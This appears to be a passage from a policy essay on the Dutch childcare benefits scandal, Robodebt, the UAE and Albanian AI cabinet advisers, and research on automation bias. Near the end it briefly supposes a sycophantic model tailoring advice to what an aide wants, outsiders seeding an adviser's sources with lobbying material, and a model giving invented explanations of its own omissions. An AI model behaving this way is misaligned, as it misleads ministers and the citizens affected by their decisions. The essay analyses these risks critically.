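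The managers decided to keep investigating parents one by one before offering them anything. They did not tell Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers. In August the National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation for the same parents. The following month Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence of parents suffering unnecessarily, an answer he later called "idiotic" under oath. It took until December 2019 for 280 of the 287 parents to receive compensation.

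According to findings by the broadcaster RTL, reported in NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021), junior officials suggested after a meeting in 2019 that the memo not be filed, so that it would not turn up in response to parliamentary questions or freedom of information requests. Their superiors did not object. The memo became known in October 2020, when the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked questions. Nextens reported that the government sent it to parliament at Omtzigt's insistence, at first without the most important parts. MPs received the full text only after someone read out the legal advice at a public hearing of the inquiry.

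In Australia, officials removed a legal warning from a paper on its way to ministers, but Palmen's warning never left the department, so no minister could have noticed that it was missing. Her position also made the warning easy to ignore. The inquiry committee found that the department's legal adviser could not advise independently of the rest of the tax service.

PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021) traced what had happened to the memo, and a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) later debated why nobody had followed it. Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

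In September 2025 the benefits service warned in an internal memo that affected parents were not receiving all the relevant documents about their cases. De Kruif reports in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* that, according to the ministry, the memo "never reached" State Secretary Palmen.

### The Rutte doctrine

Parliament saw so little partly because of the Rutte doctrine, named after the prime minister. Under it, the cabinet refused to give parliament documents that contained officials' personal policy views. The reasoning resembles the Australian argument for cabinet secrecy, which is that officials will advise more frankly if nobody can later quote them against their minister.

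The House of Representatives committee accepted in 2020 that protecting officials' personal views on policy can be legitimate, but found that ministries regularly applied this protection too broadly, citing Palmen's memo as an example. A legal adviser's conclusion that her department has broken the law is hardly a personal view on policy, and withholding it protects the department more than the adviser. The committee also found that ministries gave parliament incomplete, inaccurate or late information to get a particular legal or political result.

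In April 2021 RTL published what it said were leaked cabinet minutes. According to DutchNews.nl's *Ministers face fresh accusations of misleading MPs over child benefit scandal* (2021), ministers had deliberately withheld crucial information from parliament to shield officials from criticism, and had worried that compensating parents would set a precedent.

Rutte had promised more openness in January, and by 2026 at least some internal advice was routinely going to parliament. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*, a short note to the state secretary, officials ask her to approve a letter to parliament and to send their note with it. Under the heading for information that cannot be made public, they wrote "not applicable". Sending such notes to parliament would not have exposed Palmen's memo in 2017, because her managers never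 passed it up to a minister.

### Whom the two inquiries blamed

The first inquiry had about five months to establish what ministers and the most senior officials knew about the fraud policy. Its remit excluded the roles of junior officials and of parliament itself, as well as blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality.

The committee still held several institutions responsible. It blamed the cabinet and parliament for a rigid law, and the tax service for treating parents as a group rather than as individuals and for treating errors as fraud. It found that the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment had fallen far short in its responsibility for the policy. It also criticised the administrative courts, which for years had failed to protect individuals and changed their position only in October 2019.

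The committee was more careful in its findings about ministers. Weekers, Wiebes and Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, had all received signs that the debts were disproportionate, but none of them knew the full scale or all the methods, and none asked probing questions. In late 2014 Wiebes supported recovering only the unpaid contributions, but officials at Asscher's ministry did not want a change, and Wiebes gave it no further thought. In September 2014 Asscher had referred MPs who asked about the debts to the state secretary for finance. Because one ministry was responsible for the policy and another carried it out, each could say the other was accountable, so responsibility was diffused even with only two ministries and no complicated technology.

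*Ongekend onrecht* contains few detailed recommendations. The committee called on every state body involved to work out how to prevent a repetition and put things right. It also wanted the cabinet and the ministries' top officials to make proper record-keeping a priority.

The report came out on 17 December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Menno Snel, who had succeeded Wiebes as state secretary, had already resigned in 2019. Rutte stayed on as caretaker until the election in March and was still prime minister in April. The cabinet's resignation was an unusually strong political consequence, but it applied to the cabinet as a whole, and Rutte lost little time in office.

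Parliament then ordered a full inquiry, its most powerful kind. The inquiry held 40 public hearings and covered risk profiles, data sharing and parliament's own role. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024) concluded that all three branches of government had failed. The cabinet had made bad laws and underfunded the agencies that carried them out, and those agencies had acted unlawfully. The courts had ignored the policy's effects despite knowing how devastating they were. MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and, along with journalists, pushed for a harder line on fraud.

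This matters for accountability in Bovens's sense because parliament and the courts, the forums to which a tax service should answer, had helped to cause the harm. A department can give a forum full and honest accounts and still face no challenge if the forum wants the same crackdown. But blaming everyone gives little guidance on who should face consequences. Unlike the Australian royal commission, neither Dutch committee was set up to refer individuals to a corruption body, though each could question witnesses under oath.

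The second committee's recommendations were much more specific. It wanted judges or others to test laws against the constitution both before and after parliament passes them, a bigger budget for the data protection authority, and legal accountability for the government when it discriminates. It also proposed moving the Council of State's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary, giving people a right to personal contact with officials, improving access to legal aid, and abolishing the benefits system. The committee warned that the same patterns persisted and that further scandals could follow.

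### Compensation and reform in 2026

The tax service dropped the all-or-nothing rule in December 2019, before either inquiry. Progress on the second inquiry's recommendations has been slower. The cabinet in office when the report appeared left the substantive response to its successor, which sent it in December 2024. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee had to remind the government of its promise to report on them every year.

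By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These are the best available counts of people harmed, but they depend on who applied and how generously the ministry judged their claims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400.

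The government had spent about €6.9 billion by then and expected a final cost of up to €11.6 billion. Palmen told MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that just over €1.7 billion of the spending was basic compensation. The operation also includes debt relief, payments for additional losses, help from municipalities and schemes for children. Parents regularly go to court over delays. Judges had set the compensation agency a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

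The government aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. In September 2026, a foundation that handles claims for additional losses was settling about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). Palmen set up a taskforce. In October, the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026). A week later, the government was expected to miss its target, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

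Some of the delay may come from wrongly accepted claims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. They would make up nearly half of everyone recognised, and their compensation would total at least €600 million at the minimum payment. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that internal emails and memos showed senior officials and responsible politicians had ignored several warnings. The ministry did not expressly deny the findings, but replied that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It has no plans to reclaim the money.

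If NRC's sources are right, the state first treated honest parents as fraudsters and then accepted thousands of unfounded claims, disregarding its own staff both times. Doubting a claim made a minister look tough on fraud in 2014, but by 2022 the political pressure had reversed, and a minister who did so risked looking like the people who had caused the scandal.

### A Danish model and a Dutch search tool

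Danish welfare authorities use an algorithm called Model Abroad to look for people who still receive benefits after leaving the country without saying so. It relies partly on nationality. According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty found that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of the algorithm did not involve fraud, and called for independent audits and a ban on using citizenship data.

The 90 per cent figure refers to investigations, and an investigation that finds nothing need not leave anyone with a debt. A success rate of one in ten could even be better than officials would achieve by checking people at random. How much harm such a model does depends largely on what happens after it flags someone, including whether payments continue during the investigation. In the CAF cases, the Dutch tax service stopped payments before investigating. These points don't answer Amnesty's separate objection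 that selecting people by citizenship is discriminatory even when the investigation is painless.

In a Dutch review from 2025, the accountancy firm KPMG examined the tax service's Risk Analysis Model (RAM), which despite its name was closer to a search tool. It combined a huge amount of data about people and businesses, including their debts, personal relationships and first and second nationality. Officials could run any analysis they liked and export the results. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025), the government concluded from KPMG's work that using RAM had broken the privacy, security and archiving rules of the time.

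An investigator can test a fixed scoring model by examining its indicators and running cases through it. With an open-ended tool, the investigator needs to know what officials asked it, because he or she cannot tell from the software alone whom they singled out or why. Poor archiving makes it much harder to find out what officials asked.

The table compares Robodebt with the Dutch affair and with the Dutch compensation scheme that followed. Case handlers assessed the parents in the compensation scheme, so automation cannot explain why warnings failed there.

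| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Dutch compensation scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was automated | Averaging income and calculating debts | Selecting applications for checks | Little: case handlers assessed parents |
| Who warned | Government lawyers in 2014, later tribunals | Palmen and the Ombudsman in 2017 | Ministry insiders, according to NRC |
| Who ignored the warning | Officials who took it out of the proposal; the minister did not ask why | Benefits managers; later, ministers responded too narrowly | Senior officials and politicians, according to NRC |
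| What stopped the system | The Solicitor-General's advice in 2019 | Pressure from journalists and MPs, and a change in case law in 2019 | Nothing: nearly all assessments were complete by the end of 2025 |
| Who bore the consequences | Welfare recipients and taxpayers; two retired officials, found corrupt | Parents and taxpayers; the cabinet, which resigned | Genuine victims, who waited longer, and taxpayers |

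## Which AI systems advise ministers today, and how do they differ from Robodebt?

In Robodebt and the Dutch affair, software handled citizens' files while people wrote the advice that ministers read. The United Arab Emirates has now openly given software some of the advisory work. Albania calls a chatbot a minister, although it probably does much less than the title suggests. Elsewhere, officials and ministers use AI tools without giving them titles.

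### The UAE's cabinet adviser

The UAE began with legislative drafting. According to Middle East AI News, a trade newsletter, the cabinet created the Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 to bring AI into drafting laws and policy research. The office's system links federal and local laws, court rulings, government procedures and public services in a single map. The newsletter describes a 70 per cent speed-up as both the project's aim and a result already achieved. It is safer to read the figure as an aim, because in January 2026 the government was still developing what it calls its Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem.

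In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. According to his post, quoted in The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, the system would also have a place on the Ministerial Development Council and on the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It would analyse these bodies' decisions immediately and give them technical advice.

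*The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser*, a 2025 opinion piece in The National, says the UAE's system has no vote and does not replace ministers. It argues that a more advanced system could revise a national budget within hours by going through 30 years of fiscal policy and simulating dozens of options. The piece is enthusiastic and short on detail, but it has a point about workload, because software can read attachments that ministers skip, as Australian ministers did in 2015.

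The Cabinet AI Advisor followed on 2 September 2026. Its 32 advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before the cabinet, compare the item with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. They also connect new items to relevant past cabinet decisions, according to the technology site tbreak (2026), which cites press reports. After ministers decide, the system helps them check whether the decision is carried out. It may therefore supply the evidence on whether its own recommendations worked.

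At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from the AI adviser and other agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Dubai Media Office says the purpose is continuity of work and swift decision-making "within a governed framework", but does not describe the framework. What the system does matters far more than the number of advisers. It might only draft and circulate the text of a decision once ministers have agreed on it. It might also let ministers approve items between meetings based on an AI recommendation, in which case there may be no discussion at which a colleague could object.

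According to the official announcement, recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources", and the system must protect confidentiality and meet national cybersecurity standards. The announcement does not name the supplier or the model, or explain who approves the sources, what instructions the advisers have, what records the cabinet keeps or whether anyone outside government reviews the advice. It is also unclear whether the Cabinet AI Advisor is the National Artificial Intelligence System under a new name. Microsoft and Inception42 are bringing UAE agents into Microsoft's office software, but tbreak reports that this is a separate tool, so it does not indicate who supplies the Cabinet AI Advisor.

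The clearest official statement on responsibility came from Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human," she said, according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She promised clear legal procedures, due process and full human oversight for the system that helps to draft laws. The cabinet approved its AI adviser more than seven months later, and no published procedure for that adviser has accompanied her promise. In Bovens's terms, she said that the actor is human but did not identify which human, or which forum that person must answer to.

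Some UAE government posts and bodies with AI in their names are held by or made up of people. Omar Al Olama, who became the country's minister for AI in 2017, is a politician who makes policy about AI. In April 2026 the Ministerial Development Council became the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, chaired by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister. It reviews policies and laws that federal entities submit, and makes recommendations to the cabinet. It also supervises the spread of AI through the federal government, which aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. The council is unusual because it supervises the government's use of AI and also has the Cabinet AI Advisor to support its own work.

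The UAE government is still adding systems. On 25 November 2026 it presented a platform called FedAI, aiming to build the "fastest, most efficient government" (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online portal, where it guided people through public services. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a virtual minister and promised that public tenders would be "100 percent free of corruption". Rama said that Diella has no personal interests and no cousins, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025).

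The president's decree 331 appointed Rama as prime minister, and decree 333 appointed the cabinet. The disputed clauses made the prime minister responsible for setting up and operating the "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence, according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). Legally, then, the clauses only gave Rama an extra responsibility. He relied on this when the avatar first addressed parliament, where he introduced the avatar as part of his own responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The avatar's speech to MPs included a complaint that being called unconstitutional had hurt it.

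Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that a government's use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that it leaves the constitutional rules on responsibility and accountability unchanged.

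But the court never decided whether the clauses themselves were constitutional, because it found that it could not review them. It can review general rules, but these clauses applied only to the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but the MPs were neither party to one nor directly harmed by one. It can also examine the appointment of constitutional office-holders, but it did not regard Diella as one.

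In its full reasons, published on 9 November, the court described Diella as a program without legal capacity and held that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, disagreed and would have annulled the clauses, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court also held that the prime minister had the power to create the platform, as Aleksi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*.

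The court's principle makes it hard for Rama to blame Diella for a bad decision, but the ruling is less reassuring about who can enforce it. The court will not review Diella's appointment because the system is not really a minister, yet Rama can go on calling it one. For now, parliament is the more promising forum, since MPs can at least see from the decrees whom to question.

Diella's role in procurement is hard to establish. The court called it an instrument for processing data in public procurement and tendering, but the court was settling a legal question, so its description is weak evidence that Diella has processed any real tenders. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that Diella was technically still a chatbot. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported that in August the details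 of how it would oversee tenders had not been fully set out, although the government had promised that its decisions would be auditable. By then the project had won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries.

Diella's face and voice belong to an actor, Anila Bisha. According to her court filing, she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a chatbot on the portal, and nobody told her it would become a minister. She is suing for €1 million from the government, Rama, the state's IT agency and the company that helped make the avatar, and has asked the court to suspend the use of her image until it rules. The government rejects the claim. The lawsuit mostly concerns personal data, but it also shows how casually the government turned an information service into a cabinet member.

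In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials at the agency, known as AKSHI. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the director and deputy director, but by August 2026 they had not indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened him with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's contracts.

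This undermines Rama's argument about cousins, because the people who choose a system's data and maintain its software still have interests and relatives. It doesn't prove that Diella is corrupt or inaccurate. The Albanian political scientist Lutfi Dervishi warned in 2025 that Diella would "merely legitimize old corruption with new software" if someone fed it manipulated data.

### AI help without a title

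Most of the AI-written text that reaches ministers probably comes from ordinary office tools. In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a package of AI tools for civil servants. One of them, Redbox, was designed to help officials summarise documents and draft briefings. Another, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. An official who uses Consult may brief a minister on public opinion without having read most of the responses.

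Ministers also consult chatbots themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. *New Scientist* requested Peter Kyle's ChatGPT records and learned that Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI.

A system's title is a poor guide to its influence. Diella has a cabinet title but may never have affected a government decision. A summarising tool has no such title, but an official can paste a paragraph from it into a brief, where the minister may read it as the official's own judgement. The UAE's formal arrangement at least lets outsiders know that the system exists, so they can ask about it.

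### Which part of Robodebt is the right comparison?

Robodebt failed in two ways. Officials put a misleading proposal before ministers in 2015, and the scheme then used income averaging to charge people for debts they did not owe. Most of the lessons for AI systems that advise cabinet come from the first failure, although only the second involved software.

| | Robodebt's averaging | The 2015 advice on Robodebt | Diella, as planned | UAE Cabinet AI Advisor |
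|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Fixed arithmetic | Officials | An AI platform | 32 AI advisers |
| Output | A debt | A proposal and a summary | Help with monitoring and judging tenders | Impact assessments and recommendations |
| Directly affected | One welfare recipient | Nobody until ministers acted | The companies bidding | Nobody until ministers act |
| How to expose an error | Compare the debt with payslips | Compare the proposal with the earlier minute | Appeal against the award | Examine the sources and instructions, which are not public |

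Robodebt's income averaging applied the same calculation to every case, so one worked example was enough to reveal the flaw, and the government could eventually cancel all the debts of that kind together. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, so an auditor who finds a mistake in one recommendation learns rather little about the next.

Welfare systems also produce enough decisions to sample. Investigators could check a random sample of the Dutch "malice or gross negligence" labels because there were tens of thousands of them. Cabinets make far fewer decisions, and these rarely resemble one another. They also never see what would have happened under the option they rejected. Testers could run an AI adviser on old proposals whose outcomes are known, but many models' training data will include those outcomes, so a model that warns against Robodebt today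 may only be repeating what was written about it afterwards.

If Diella does come to judge tenders, it will be more comparable to Robodebt's income averaging, because each result will affect particular companies that have reason to check it. The UAE's adviser is better compared with the officials who wrote and summarised the 2015 Robodebt proposal.

### What carries over from 2015

If the Australian committee had used an AI adviser in March 2015 and given it only the misleading proposal, the adviser would probably have repeated, clearly and confidently, that no legislation was necessary. If it had also been given the minute Morrison signed in February, it could have pointed out that the same department had just written the opposite. The best argument for having such an adviser is that current models are good at comparing documents in this way and do not tire after reading many proposals.

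An AI adviser only works if someone gives it the right documents. Linking a new item to past cabinet decisions, as the UAE's adviser does, would not have turned up the February minute or the 2014 legal advice in 2015, because neither was a cabinet decision. Withnell had to delete sentences from a proposal to hide the averaging. With an AI adviser, an official could achieve much the same by leaving a file out of the approved sources, perhaps without meaning to mislead.

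An AI digest would do the same job as the Green Brief, and busy ministers would have the same reasons to read nothing else. A proposal may also be shortened more times. A department could draft it with one tool, Finance could summarise it with another, and a minister's aide could ask a third for the main points. A phrase such as "may require legislation" could easily be lost while everyone assumed somebody else had read the original.

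The time pressure present in Robodebt also affects AI advice, although AI could ease it. If software does the first analysis in minutes, officials could spend the time saved on checking it. But a government may prefer to shorten the timetable, and a prime minister in a hurry might question why departments still need to see a draft ten business days before the meeting. Sheikh Mohammed's stated aim for the UAE's system is "faster and more accurate decisions", but these goals can conflict when accuracy depends on a lawyer in another ministry having time to object.

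### Where the comparison is looser

Officials in 2015 knew that Morrison wanted savings, and they produced a proposal that offered them. A sycophantic language model could do something similar if an aide asked it for savings that need no new law. The resulting proposals might look similar, but the remedies would differ. The prospect of a corruption finding like the one against Withnell may deter other officials, but it would not deter a model. The government would have to change the model's instructions, replace the model, or hold someone responsible for accepting its output.

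Robodebt also left recipients to disprove their debts. Officials who disagree with an AI recommendation could face a similar burden if their minister expects them to prove the system wrong, but they would have colleagues, lawyers and a salary, and no debt collector would pursue them. There is no public evidence yet on whether officials in the UAE face this burden.

The Dutch risk model is another loose parallel. The regulator could see that the model used nationality as an indicator and object to it. An AI adviser might recommend a rule that uses no such indicator but still falls hardest on the same families, perhaps because the policies it learned from had that effect. Someone would have to work out how the rule would affect different groups, as a good policy analyst should for any proposal.

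### What is new

If a minister's aide asks an official three times to soften a warning, the official might complain and could later testify about it. An aide using a language model can reword the question ten times and put only the most agreeable reply in the minister's papers, without telling anyone about the other nine.

Questioning a model afterwards is also less useful than questioning a human witness. The Australian anti-corruption inquiry relied partly on witnesses' admissions. If investigators asked a model why it omitted a legal risk, it would generate a new answer, which might sound plausible without describing what produced the original advice.

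A single AI system can also advise people who are supposed to check one another. Under the UAE's 2025 plan, the National Artificial Intelligence System would advise the boards of federal entities, the ministerial council that reviews those entities' proposals, and the cabinet that makes the final decision. If the system missed a problem when advising a board, it might miss it again when advising the council and the cabinet, and ministers could take the three bodies' agreement as reassurance. The departments that read the 2015 Robodebt proposal had different staff and different interests, although Robodebt showed that separate readers don't guarantee that problems will be caught.

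Finally, outsiders may try to influence an AI system's advice through the material it uses. The UAE's system compares proposals with best practice around the world, so a company or a foreign government has a reason to publish reports that present its preferred policy as best practice. Lobbyists have always written for officials, but they can now produce such material cheaply and in bulk, and a model may lack information about who paid for it. A closed list of approved sources gives some protection, but it could also exclude the newspapers, charities and academics who might be the first to notice that a policy is harming people.

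## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

When a government says that humans will stay responsible for what an AI adviser recommends, it assumes that those humans can tell when the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1990s, mostly on students, pilots, cadets and people who process applications, not ministers. They have found that people do follow wrong advice from machines, which is known as "automation bias", but also ignore a good deal of right advice. Sometimes their employer's wishes explain their behaviour better than the machine's advice does.

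### Two kinds of error

Psychologists distinguish between commission errors, where people follow a wrong prompt even though better information is available, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that reported events and indicated which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

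The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In six other cases, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and only one student resisted them all. Students who made more errors also tended to say that the aid had let them offload responsibility for watching the instruments.

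In the 1999 paper's experiment, the aid improved students' overall performance but made them worse at catching its mistakes. Students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses over 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. According to the abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of all 100 taken together.

Errors of omission are probably more dangerous for a cabinet than errors of commission. A minister can question a dubious claim in an AI summary, but nothing in the summary would show that a legal warning had been left out.

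### Cadets, bankers and caseworkers

Later experiments mostly measured commission errors. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. Participants then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so a switch was often a correction, and the results show how easily the AI swayed people rather than how often it misled them. This weakens the usual reading that a little knowledge breeds overconfidence.

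*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also been to university. The table gives the results for the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | General public |
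|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer the AI had suggested | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are more useful than the paper's headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, because they cover only the rounds in which the AI could have misled anyone. The headline figures are shares of all the rounds, including those where the AI was right.

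The last row, which the paper calls algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. Each of the 236 cadets played five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The table lists 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had no reason to switch, so if those rounds are included, the paper overstates how often people rejected good advice.

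The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment cannot establish that. They were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people more like the caseworkers in the welfare affairs. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. About a third worked alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the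 rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the generic AI still changed who got the job or the loan. Participants working alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The gender difference disappeared among those with the fair AI.

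Ministers may not be able to guard against a biased AI adviser just by overruling it often. A system that leans slightly towards one kind of policy could shift a government's decisions over several years, even if ministers reject much of its advice and no single brief looks wrong.

There is also evidence for selective adherence. In experiments on public-sector decisions that Gaudeul and colleagues cite, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

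For *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow interviewed front-line public servants who used algorithmic tools. They most often said they combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring it was the second most common response, and deferring to it was rare. These accounts may be unreliable, because people may not know, or may not admit, how much a tool influenced them. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots who described their decisions afterwards often remembered seeing cues that had not been there. If an inquiry asks a minister years later what he or she looked at besides the AI's summary, the answer could be just as sincere and unreliable.

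The aids in these experiments were prediction models or simulated advisers that gave a short answer, not language models writing several pages of argument. Even for hiring, a much-studied use of AI, few evaluations compare the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted decisions (Kaya and Bogers, 2026). Applying the findings to cabinet advice therefore takes some guesswork.

### Was Robodebt a case of automation bias?

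Robodebt is a poor example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, though it is often cited as one. A person can show automation bias only if they have a chance to judge the output. Compliance officers had that chance before Robodebt, but under the new scheme usually no official checked the averaged figure against a payslip.

Senior officials had contrary evidence, including the 2014 legal advice and, later, a series of tribunal rulings. But they also had a budget measure whose savings depended on averaging. If clerks had done the same sums by hand, the savings would have been just as attractive and the legal advice just as unwelcome, so the officials would have had the same reasons to defend the scheme. The computer made averaging cheap enough to use on hundreds of thousands of people, but it doesn't explain why officials believed in averaging, or said they did.

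The ministers who approved the scheme in 2015 made something closer to an omission error. Their papers contained no legal warning, so they assumed there was no legal problem. But they relied on officials, not software, which suggests that people can become as complacent about a trusted department as about software.

The Dutch affair is a more likely example of officials accepting wrong advice from a machine. Officials did not know why an application had a high risk score, so some may have assumed that a flagged family had done something wrong. Testing this would require comparing how officials judged the same file with and without the flag. Even then, the tax service's savings target could have made officials look for mistakes in unflagged files too.

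Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction for armies. If commanders choose standing procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders, not with a bias in the soldiers. The bankers and recruiters whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed also saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

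The difference matters because training can help officials notice errors, but it won't make them report an error the minister would rather not hear about. Comparing how the same people treat welcome and unwelcome advice can help tell the two causes apart. If a department accepts an AI forecast of large savings but sends a forecast of large costs back for three rounds of checking, its staff are not accepting advice just because it comes from a machine.

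### Why a language model's mistakes are hard to see

In the flight simulator, people could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always right. To check an AI summary of a long report, an official has to read much of the report, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. An official who asks how a new benefit rule will affect employment in five years may have nothing to check the answer against.

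A model's fluent writing also lacks the warning signs that experienced readers look for in an official's draft, where vague or clumsy prose can mean the writer was tired or uninformed. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out that it is becoming harder to tell whether persuasive AI output is correct.

Some of what a model writes is in effect a guess. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a citation to a nonexistent article under the name of a real author or journal. A search tool can help prevent this, but a real article may still not support the claim it is cited for. Counting only correct answers can hide the problem. Suppose two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other ten, one responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets them all wrong. Their scores are the same, but a minister using the second model would receive ten false statements in the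 same tone as the true ones.

Better models do not necessarily solve this, because people check less when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. For example, if one factual statement in 50 is wrong and the errors are independent, an official who checks ten statements has about an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. But a brief with 20 statements has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error.

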